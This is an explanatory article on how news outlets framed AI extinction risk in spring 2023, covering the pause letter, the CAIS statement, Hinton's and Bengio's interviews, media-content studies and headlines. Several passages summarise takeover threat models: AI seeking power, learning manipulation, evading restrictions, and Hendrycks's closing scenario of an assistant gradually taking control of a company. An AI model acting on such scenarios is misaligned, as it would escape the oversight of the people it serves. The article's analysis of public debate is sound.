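# How news media framed AI extinction risk in spring 2023

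## The events of March to June 2023 and how much AI news concerned extinction

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. The wider term existential risk also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control or most of humanity's potential. Philosophers and a fairly small group of AI researchers had argued about both for two decades. News outlets had covered the subject occasionally, mostly when someone famous raised it, as the physicist Stephen Hawking did in a BBC interview in December 2014. Between March and June 2023 it became a running story. Heads of AI companies and some of the field's most cited scientists said publicly that the risk deserved attention, and newspapers, magazines and television programmes had to decide how to present it.

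They made that decision during a boom in AI news, most of which had nothing to do with extinction. The best-remembered headlines of that spring were not typical of what a regular reader saw. Most stories were about new chatbots, share prices, homework, and immediate harms, meaning damage AI already does or soon could do, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss.

### Framing and agenda-setting

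The usual definition of a frame comes from *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). A text frames an issue when it selects some aspects and makes them stand out, and in doing so does one or more of four things: defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, passes moral judgement or suggests a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war, which typically presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheism and aggression as the grounds for moral judgement, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

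The information a frame omits can matter as much as the information it includes. Entman supported this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the first programme would "save 200", 72% chose it, compared with 22% when told that 400 would die under the same programme.

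*Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) distinguishes agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. An editor who runs ten AI stories in a week puts AI on readers' minds whatever the stories say. Scheufele and Tewksbury suspected that exposure alone might be enough for agenda-setting, whereas a frame probably works only on people who pay some attention. Both effects were possible in 2023, because the amount of AI news and its tone were changing at the same time.

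### Five events

- 14 March: OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a much stronger language model than the one ChatGPT had started with in November 2022.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, put this date on an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Most news outlets picked up the pause letter a week later.
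- 29 March: TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had written about extinction risk since the early 2000s. He thought the pause letter asked for too little. He expected superhuman AI, built under anything like current conditions, to kill everyone, and he wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs, with states ready to bomb a rogue data centre.
- 1 May: The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers.
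- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement.

The pause letter covered more than extinction. Its concerns included propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might one day replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. Good Morning America's report on the later statement repeated the letter's warning that AI able to compete with human intelligence could bring "profound risks to society and humanity".

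The extinction statement was a single 22-word sentence with no such list. Its signatories agreed that the whole world should give priority to reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should to other "societal-scale risks", and named pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

The two documents also had different kinds of signatories. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction statement, including the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed the pause letter, but Roose noted that not many were from the leading labs. The May statement made a stranger and more newsworthy story than the March letter because the people running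 the labs were warning about what they were building, whereas the letter came from outsiders and rivals asking them to stop.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun of Meta, who did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that none of Meta's leaders had signed. Signatories from outside computing included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the singer Grimes. A reporter for Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) asked the climate campaigner Bill McKibben whether signing might draw attention away from his own cause. He answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and was always hopeful that it might deal with one of these problems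 in time.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which risks mattered and what to do about them, and that a list of 30 proposed interventions "dilutes the message". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) includes a second reason, from a preamble: people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a brief text would let experts see how many others shared that concern. Hendrycks called this a "coming out" for some industry leaders, as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* reported. He thought many people in the field held such views privately while assuming that only a handful of "doomers" did.

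The pause letter fulfilled all four of Entman's framing functions. The problem was AI that nobody could reliably control, the cause was an "out-of-control race" between labs, the judgement was that unelected technology executives should not settle such matters, and the remedy was a pause. The extinction statement was so brief that it named a problem and ranked it but gave no cause or remedy. DW noted that it did not describe the risks or make anyone responsible for reducing them.

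The statement didn't explain how AI might cause extinction, so journalists had to find explanations elsewhere. DW used a CAIS newsletter about Bengio's views to explain that an AI might pursue harmful goals because a malicious person gave it some, someone specified its goal badly, it developed dangerous subgoals, or something like evolutionary pressure made it selfish. Other newsrooms could explain the risk differently. The headline of CAIS's own press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about its size, although the signatories had agreed only on its priority. The release also mentioned immediate harms, and Hendrycks said in it that governments and industry had to face both those harms and the risk of extinction.

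### How much of the news was about danger, and how much about extinction

The best measurement of coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch is a content analysis, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months either side of the launch. They came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. Software labelled each of the 49,120 sentences about AI by the kinds of situation its words evoke. "Warn", for instance, evokes a situation with a speaker and a topic.

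The monthly average rose from 132 AI articles to 842. The share containing danger-related language rose much less, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Together, these changes raised the number of such articles on these sites from roughly 50 a month to roughly 377. Nearly all of that increase came from the growth in AI news overall, which is a change in agenda-setting more than in framing.

The framing also changed. Danger-related language includes words about weapons, arrests and theft, so an article about AI catching fraudsters would count. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore had two coders read 200 danger-related sentences from each half of the year and classify AI's role in each. In the first half, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences (35% for one coder, 31% for the other), and in more than a quarter it was helping against a danger or playing some other positive role. In the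 second half, AI was the source of the danger in about two thirds (64% and 67.5%).

The coders also sorted the dangers by type. Each cell gives the two coders' counts out of 200 sentences.

| Danger from AI | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or very broad | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Existential, including extinction | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
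| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
| All | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |

Ryazanov and colleagues attributed the shift mainly to particular misuses such as fraud and abuse, with vague threats as a second factor. Their counts suggest a somewhat different explanation. Sentences about crime and cheating increased quickly from a low base, but those about vague danger roughly doubled, adding far more sentences than any other type. Sentences about existential danger also increased, but more slowly than the rest, so their share of the sentences in which AI was the threat fell from about a third before ChatGPT to about a quarter afterwards. About 1.9% of articles in each half mentioned artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what a person can. With only 200 sentences from each half, these smaller shifts are weak evidence.

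The researchers left out paywalled newspapers, so this corpus lacks The New York Times and The Washington Post, which did a good deal to launch the extinction story. The corpus also ends one day after the extinction statement, so it includes coverage of the pause letter and Hinton's departure but almost none of the coverage that the statement prompted.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. They used a language model to find the 16,312 that reported some negative impact and to sort those impacts into types. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of these 16,312 articles (6.7% in North America and 9.0% in Europe). Societal risks, chiefly economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related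 risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9%.

The percentages are shares of the articles that reported harm from AI, which make up well under half of all the AI articles in the sample. Existential risks account for a little under 3% of all 42,853 AI articles. Even that overstates extinction coverage, because the category also includes loss of control and AI that works against human interests. But the figure could be too low for spring 2023, because it averages almost three years, so a few intense weeks would barely change it, and because the sample consists of free outlets. The sorting was also rough. The researchers kept only categories in which the model identified at least 70% of what human coders had found.

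Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three authors, looked more closely at US outlets. When covering the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets tended to write about mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning ones tended to write about systems that were unreliable or easy to trick.

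Headlines focused more on danger. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 UK headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023 and grouped them by theme. They named the largest group "Impending Danger"; it contained 248 headlines, or 37%. Another 26% explained what the technology was or announced a product, and 13% described something useful it could do. The monthly number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. Danger accounted for 47% of headlines in The Times, a broadsheet, and 29% in the Daily Mail, a tabloid, though the Mail's sample was tiny.

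That 37% includes headlines about risks other than extinction. One of the theme's three published examples is about Musk warning of "annihilation", but another is about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Roe and Perkins did not count extinction separately. Editors also have the most reason to be dramatic in headlines, so a study of headlines will find more alarm than a study of whole articles from the same newspapers.

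### Alarmist, promotional or cautious

Scholars have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. Roe and Perkins found UK headlines prone to sensationalism, and Ryazanov and colleagues described a turn towards a more cautious and even alarmist stance. Allaham and colleagues saw little sign that news coverage had adopted a doomsday narrative. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, went further. He argued in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that AI coverage mostly follows the industry's lead and is generally positive. He acknowledged the "AI panic" that the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented, in which journalists put extinction claims first and so draw attention away from present problems, but he considered it the smaller part of the coverage.

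Much of this disagreement comes from the samples. Nielsen relied on a 2018 Reuters Institute study in which nearly 60% of UK articles on AI followed industry products, initiatives or announcements, and on a review of 30 published studies that found largely positive coverage. Most of that work predates ChatGPT, as he said. Roe and Perkins cite the same 2018 research for the opposite point, that British media dwelt on sensational existential threats. Both can be right, because a newspaper may print dozens of product stories and an occasional story about killer robots. Which of these a scholar stresses depends on whether they are studying who sets the subject of coverage or the tone of the most striking stories.

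The answer also depends on the subject matter. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* (Frost and Carter, 2020) coded 136 items, mostly news articles, about AI in medical screening and diagnosis. All but one mentioned benefits, but only nine mentioned ethical, legal or social problems.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal and found cautious reporting that focused more on present uses than on speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. The result is valuable because the other samples lack these paywalled papers, but the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before the boom, so they cannot settle how the papers covered AI during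 it.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes all of spring 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their results. They found comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate damage in all three papers, and a good deal of conflict between companies, governments and experts. The coverage repeatedly presented AI as inevitable, with only its course in doubt, rather than simply hyping it. Magalhães thinks this still served the large technology companies, since it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology outright.

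That finding also suggests why the same story could be called both "alarmist", for what it says about AI, and "industry-led", for whose words and announcements it is built on. A report on the extinction statement would count as alarming in a study of tone, and it could count as industry-led in a study of sources because the chief executives of three leading AI companies had signed the statement.

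## The "godfathers of AI" and the television interviews

News coverage of extinction risk often focused on a person. There was no accident to investigate and nothing to film, only a prediction, so the story depended heavily on who was making it. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a later magazine profile, approached AI through Geoffrey Hinton. Its writer told Scanlan of the journalism site Nieman Storyboard that AI was too sprawling a subject for one piece, but that writing about Hinton "would get you into the ballpark". Daily reporters had to cover the same sprawling subject in far less space.

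### A nickname older than the story

Journalists were calling Hinton a godfather years before he warned about extinction. Around 2017, when Toronto's Vector Institute for AI research was new, he told The Daily Telegraph that he felt "slightly embarrassed by being called the godfather", as the University of Toronto reported. At the time, he was called the godfather of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In the Telegraph's series, which was about Toronto's AI boom, Hinton was cheerful and thought automation need not frighten anyone if society shared the gains.

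The plural "godfathers" came later than the singular. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, dates it to 2019, when Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun received their Turing Award. By spring 2023 Hinton seems to have got used to the name, as Goodyear writes in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* that he embraces it. The name originally honoured past work, but it now also served as a credential for predicting where that work would lead.

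### Hinton leaves Google

The New York Times headline about Hinton on 1 May was "‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". Mayalo (2024) noted in *Profile* that Hinton was a big name in AI but largely unknown outside it. Most readers therefore had to rely on the nickname to understand his standing in the field.

Hinton's resignation made him more believable, because a scientist who gives up a post to speak looks more sincere than one who keeps it. But he gave up less than the headline suggested, since he was 75 and had worked at Google part-time, as CNN mentioned. That is no reason to doubt his motive, which he confirmed himself.

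Cade Metz, who wrote the article, also reported that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work, though he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. When people asked how he could work on something dangerous, Hinton used to paraphrase a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet", but he had stopped doing so.

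Hinton feared that bad actors would misuse AI, that false images and text would leave people unable "to know what is true anymore", and that machines would take more than the "drudge work" from human jobs. In the longer term, he worried about systems that learn unexpected behaviour from their data and run code they have written themselves. Metz called this last danger a threat to humanity, which can mean extinction or something less severe.

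Hinton objected to the article the same day, but not to its account of the risks. He tweeted that Metz had implied he left to criticise Google, when in fact he had left so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". The implication probably came from Metz's line that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies until he had quit. CNN reported the correction, as did Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he had quit "to more freely criticize the industry he helped create", which is close to the reading he rejected.

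Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported that Hinton "partly regrets" his work. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) left out "partly", although its headline gave misuse by bad actors as the reason for his regret. By October, U of T News' *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023) was reporting that Hinton had told the CBS programme 60 Minutes he had no regrets.

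Coverage increasingly emphasized the longer-term danger over the others. Neowin, summarizing the Times report, wrote that AI might "even get rid of humanity itself". Another headline reported Hinton as saying that "AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it", and did not mention fake images, lost jobs or bad actors.

Editors were only partly responsible for this, because Hinton himself dwelt on the longer-term danger in a run of interviews that week. On 2 May he described to the BBC a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power (reported in Fortune by Taylor, 2023). On 3 May he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us" (Fortune, 2023). The headline of *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) ended with Hinton's own question,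 "How do we survive that?" In *The godfather of AI*, an interview with Hinton for The Spectator, Lazarus (2023) wrote that he now believed AI could wipe out humanity.

The extinction headlines reported something Hinton did think possible, but they didn't convey as well how tentatively he put it. He told Goodyear's colleague Nil Köksal that it was "conceivable" that advanced intelligence could take over. The headline used the second half of his remark, that this "would mean the end of people".

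### Bengio and LeCun

On 31 May, a day after the extinction statement, the BBC ran the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". The story had the same elements as the Hinton story, and Landymore's *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret* used the subheading "Godfather Part II".

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio later called the BBC headline "a statement I never made". He says he told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field, especially those who had built a career and an identity on doing something useful. Pringle and Landymore both also quote him as saying "You could say I feel lost" in the interview, followed by a remark about having to keep going. The word "lost" therefore seems to be Bengio's, while the BBC added "over life's work".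 The addition had some basis, since he also writes that he was asking himself whether his research was still aligned with his values. But the headline presented a change of mind in progress as a verdict on his career.

Other outlets linked Bengio's feelings to the statement he had just signed. City AM's *AI ‘godfather’ feels ‘lost’ over life’s work* added that experts had warned of "extinction of humanity", and the headline of Reynolds's report for the PA news agency, *‘I feel lost’*, included "wipe out humanity". Bengio had also told the BBC that governments should register and audit companies building powerful AI, and that people who work on it should have ethical training. City AM and PA reported some of these proposals near the top of their articles but not in the headlines.

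Pringle's article opens by saying that the three godfathers have turned to warning the industry to slow down, but it later describes LeCun as "far less worried" and quotes him asking, "Why slow down the progress of knowledge and science?" Grouping the three under one nickname implied that they shared an opinion, which the article's own reporting contradicted.

Two weeks later, at a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and that nobody would build a system they knew to be unsafe. He compared asking now how to make it safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He thought people who expect AI to take over are projecting human nature onto machines. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, which Pringle quotes, he had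 argued that humans evolved to link intelligence with dominance, but that intelligence alone does not create a wish to dominate.

Newsrooms did report Yann LeCun's dissent, and some called him a "godfather" too. Digital Trends' headline, *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, is as direct as anything written about Hinton. NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* (2023) named his employer in the headline and used "godfather" only in the article text. Naming Meta could suggest a commercial interest to readers, just as Hinton's departure from Google could suggest independence.

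*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported a survey of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit, including those of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Of these, 42% thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, while the other 58% said this could never happen and that they were not worried. The headline began with the minority, most of whom had no special knowledge of AI, and then presented LeCun, a Turing Award winner, as the exception.

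The nickname has some basis, since these three men did much of the work behind today's AI. Someone who understands how neural networks learn also has better grounds than most for an opinion about whether those networks will overtake people. Bengio, for example, relies on a technical argument he credits to Hinton, that digital systems can share what they have learned vastly faster than people can by talking.

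Readers couldn't tell from the "godfather" label that people with the same prize disagree, or that building a technology and forecasting its effects are different skills. Hinton's forecasts had changed a lot. CNN found a 2021 speech in which he said autonomous weapons were "much more terrifying" than a robot takeover, which he thought "a very long way off". Bengio went from expecting human-level AI in decades or centuries to giving it a 90% chance of arriving in five to 20 years. Scientists should change their minds on new evidence, but these changes also show how uncertain the estimates were. Bengio writes that nobody has statistics on living alongside machines cleverer than people, so researchers used to controlled experiments have to reason more as social scientists do.

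### What television asked, and what it put in the headline

CBS had asked Hinton about extinction in March, five weeks before he made news by leaving Google. Nearly half an hour into the interview, Brook Silva-Braga told him he could laugh off "the most pointed version of the question", then asked for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity". Hinton said they were somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent" and laughed, then added that it was "not inconceivable" and "that's all I'll say". He thought sensible people would develop AI in a way that prevented this, but the political system needed everybody to be sensible, and he had just been talking about what Vladimir Putin might do with autonomous weapons.

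None of this appeared in the channel's headlines. CBS News titled the video *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" talks impact and potential of new AI*. The written story, which the local station News On 6 ran as *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In*, featured Hinton's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution, electricity and "maybe the wheel". But other articles soon quoted "not inconceivable", often without much of its context. Mayalo's profile, published 18 months later, opens with the question and leaves out the invitation to laugh it off.

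When Jake Tapper interviewed Hinton on CNN on 2 May, the danger had become the main subject. Hinton called himself "just a scientist who suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us". He said there were very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that AI would learn manipulation from people and find ways around restrictions. He had not signed the pause letter because, if Americans stopped, "people in China wouldn't", but he had no solution to offer.

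*Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, Korn's article for CNN, left out of its title the qualifier in Hinton's statement that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". A whistleblower usually exposes an employer's wrongdoing, but only the day before, Hinton had made a point of saying that Google had behaved responsibly.

Public television interviewed Hinton twice in the following week. Bennett and Cuevas's headline for the PBS NewsHour interview of 5 May was about the dangers AI posed "to society". Four days later, in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), Christiane Amanpour introduced him as someone who believed the threat might be more urgent than climate change, "if you can imagine that".

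Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME came up on television as a joke. At the White House briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, which he said the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, answered seriously, citing principles the administration had published the previous October. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky, without naming him, as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

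The White House transcript marks laughter at this point and several more times before the exchange ends. Jean-Pierre complimented Doocy on his delivery. Doocy tried again ("It sounds crazy. But is it?"), and she replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place", a phrase she used in some form five times. He also asked whether President Biden worried that AI "could become self-aware", which was not the danger in the quotation. She thanked him for the drama and moved on.

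Fox News gave its own report a sober headline, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, and quoted Yudkowsky at more length. Other outlets emphasized the laughter. Mediaite's headline began *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* and went on to mention a "Robot Apocalypse", while The Independent ran *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023). The most extreme prediction of the spring had reached the White House within a day or so, but viewers learned almost nothing about why anyone believed it.

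Elon Musk's interview with Tucker Carlson, which Fox began broadcasting on 17 April, mixed extinction with party politics and a product launch. In a preview that Fox News had released, Musk called AI more dangerous than badly designed aircraft or cars. He said it could bring "civilizational destruction", and that the probability was not trivial "however small one may regard" it. Carlson asked whether it was conceivable that AI could take control and make decisions for people, with nobody able to turn it off. "Yeah, absolutely," said Musk. He was agreeing that this was conceivable, but the Daily Caller News Foundation's headline, *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization*, reported him as saying that AI could do it.

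Carlson was more interested in bias. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he said that the "deeper problem" was not that AI might enslave people but that its makers could program it to lie "for political effect". The article led with TruthGPT, the chatbot Musk planned as a rival to ChatGPT. Musk presented it as a safety measure. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to annihilate. *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) covered the second part of the interview, focusing on voting and regulation. The Associated Press story, which Fortune ran as *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), pointed out in the headline that Musk had called for a halt to AI development only weeks before.

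### The Tow Center study

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism used an archive of television news to measure how much American channels covered chatbots. Its study in the Columbia Journalism Review, written about six months after ChatGPT's launch, found almost daily stories from early 2023. The business channels, led by CNBC, covered chatbots most steadily. The cable news channels covered them less, and CNN and Fox News gave ChatGPT more time than MSNBC did. Fox often mentioned Musk and raised concerns about political bias, and one of its hosts called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon".

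These figures measure coverage of chatbots, so they don't show how often any channel mentioned human extinction. CNBC's lead probably reflects interest in Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as businesses.

In an interview for the study, Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University complained of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding. He said people already have active robots from films in mind, and news coverage can reinforce that picture. The article cites some of the follow-up to Hinton's interview as an example of this science-fiction picture. Diakopoulos later worked with Allaham on the count that found little sign of a doomsday narrative in AI news as a whole.

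Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society objected to reports that chatbots think, know or want things, and said coverage was overlooking the concentration of money and power in a few companies. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought coverage tended to follow what companies said their technology would do. Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, blamed shrinking newsrooms and the pursuit of web traffic more than individual journalists.

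The article urges editors to reconsider whose comments on AI count as newsworthy, but none of its own interviewees argued for taking extinction risk seriously.

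## Front pages, the TIME cover and headlines that went beyond their sources

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on Tuesday, 30 May. The next morning, three British national newspapers made it their main story: The Times, the Daily Mail and the i. The PA news agency reviewed the front pages of 12 papers in *What the papers say*, which ran in the Guernsey Press. Four of them (The Guardian, The Daily Telegraph, The Independent and the Daily Mirror) led on a row over whether the Covid-19 inquiry would see Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages. The other five each led on a different story, including western pressure on Turkey to let Sweden join Nato, a sacked primary school teacher and, in the Daily Star, a Russian "espionage whale".

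A quarter of the papers led on human extinction on the day the story was freshest. The share was lower in Ireland, where that morning's front pages covered the census, a fraud gang and the crumbliness of chocolate flakes, according to the Meath Chronicle's *What the papers say*.

A count of lead stories misses papers that covered the statement less prominently. The Independent (2023), for example, ran a report on it in the same edition as its WhatsApp front page. The report described the statement as a call for regulators and lawmakers to take "severe risks" more seriously. The signatories had not addressed regulators or anyone else, but the report at least made clear that they were asking for something.

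### From the statement to the headlines

The signatories had asked the world to give the risk of extinction priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They named no probability, date or mechanism, though they did assume that some risk exists, since otherwise there would be nothing to reduce. Headline writers had to turn this into a few words:

- The New York Times: "A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn"
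- The BBC: "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn"
- The Times: "AI pioneers fear extinction"
- The Daily Mail: "A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’", with "Threat ‘as bad as nuclear war’" underneath

The New York Times stayed closest to the statement's wording by keeping the phrase "risk of extinction". The Times dropped the word "risk" and added an emotion. The Mail replaced "extinction" with a more violent phrase, and according to the PA review the i also told its readers that AI could wipe out humanity. All four headlines in the list left out the signatories' only request, which was to make reducing the risk a priority.

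Socialist Standard's *Cooking the Books 1* objected that The Times's front page went beyond the statement it covered. The newspaper's opening sentence reported that more than 350 experts had warned of "the possibility that the technology could lead to the extinction of humanity", and the magazine replied that the statement "doesn't actually say this". The objection is too strong. Nobody asks governments to mitigate a risk they consider impossible, so "could" is a reasonable inference if readers take it to mean "might conceivably" and not "is likely to".

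The comparison with nuclear war was a bigger change. A government can treat floods and terrorism as priorities without thinking them equally likely or deadly. The Times nevertheless reported that the experts saw AI as being "as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war or pandemic" unless it was regulated, and the Mail's subheading made a similar claim about the size of the threat. Roose began his New York Times article by writing that the industry leaders wanted AI considered a societal risk "on a par with" nuclear war and pandemics.

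The Center for AI Safety helped the newspapers with this. Reporters who worked from its press release, rather than from the statement alone, would have found the comparison already made. The release's headline included "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the text Dan Hendrycks compared the moment with the time before the atomic bomb and said AI needed the same level of effort that countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

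The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who signed the statement, called the press coverage "surprising to me" in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* and quoted the New York Times and BBC headlines. He wrote that he did not think AI posed any risk of human extinction. He thought it posed "a similar risk to pandemics and nuclear war", one worth taking seriously without panic, and he had taken the statement to mean that.

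Schneier's complaint does not fit easily into a simple account of media distortion, because the word he objected to, "extinction", was in the text he signed. He did agree that AI is a threat of roughly the same order as nuclear war, a claim the text did not make. He acknowledged his mistake, writing that he should have "focused on the word 'extinction'" and should learn not to sign group statements. Both the list of names under the statement and the headlines about what "experts" or "pioneers" feared implied more agreement than existed.

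### The articles under the headlines

*A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'*, Allen's short report in the Mail, opens by repeating the headline's claim, this time without quotation marks, as something industry leaders "warned yesterday". The text of the statement appears in the fifth paragraph. Nobody in the article says "could wipe out humanity" or "as bad as nuclear war". British papers often use single quotation marks in headlines to attribute a claim to somebody else. Regular readers may understand that, but the marks also make a paraphrase look like a quotation.

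The signatories had given no mechanism for extinction, so Allen had to find some. She writes that the greater worry is that AI could spark a war through fake news or help someone develop chemical weapons. She also mentions Elon Musk's idea that AI systems might compete with people, and "major concerns" about systems developing something like a mind, citing the Google engineer who lost his job after saying that a chatbot was sentient. Most of these would be terrible without killing everyone, and whether an AI is sentient is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A reader could finish the article without learning why an AI researcher might expect extinction.

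The Times did better on this point. Its explanation, quoted in Socialist Standard, was that a very powerful AI whose interests differ from ours might replace people or "unwittingly destroy us". This is a short version of the usual argument, and The Times attributed it to "some computer scientists".

The Mail quoted sceptics only at the very end. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called the story of machines surpassing and threatening people "unrealistic". Oscar Maldonado of the University of Surrey said the issue was much more "what we do to each other using AI". Roose put a caveat in his sixth paragraph, noting that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining" how AI would cause the disruption they predicted. He later gave the view of sceptics who consider the technology too immature to threaten humanity's existence.

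Short reports could also include the disagreement. The Week's *Ten Things You Need to Know Today* (2023), a daily digest, gave the story one paragraph on 31 May. The heading was "AI doom debate", so even someone who read only that would know that experts disagreed. Half of the paragraph went to experts who thought the fears "overblown", including one who said AI researchers mostly respond to such prophecies by "face palming".

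At least one newspaper may have told its readers nearly the opposite of what the statement said. A commenter on Schneier's blog reported that the printed Metro had a paragraph, missing from the online version he saw, in which the experts worried about jobs and political upheaval "rather than that they will make up their minds to kill us". One reader's transcription is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, somebody at Metro found extinction so implausible that they replaced it with a more familiar fear.

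### TIME's "The End of Humanity"

TIME put AI extinction risk on the cover of its issue dated 12 June. The cover line was "The End of Humanity", followed by a smaller question, "How Real Is the Risk?" The "a" and "i" in "humanity" glowed to spell "AI".

The coverage inside the magazine presented the end of humanity as much less certain. It included a piece by the man who had organised the statement. Hendrycks (2023), in *Survival of the Fittest*, begins by acknowledging that experts still debate the exact nature of the risks, then asks readers to imagine a chief executive with an AI assistant. The assistant drafts emails and suggests purchases so well that the executive gives it the whole inbox and then access to the bank accounts. After months without a mistake, the executive stops checking its work. Rivals who give their AI less control fall behind, which is a reason to hand over more.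 By the end the executive's job is "largely nominal", autonomous AI corporations run the economy, and people notice too late that they have lost control. Hendrycks expected the same competition between nations.

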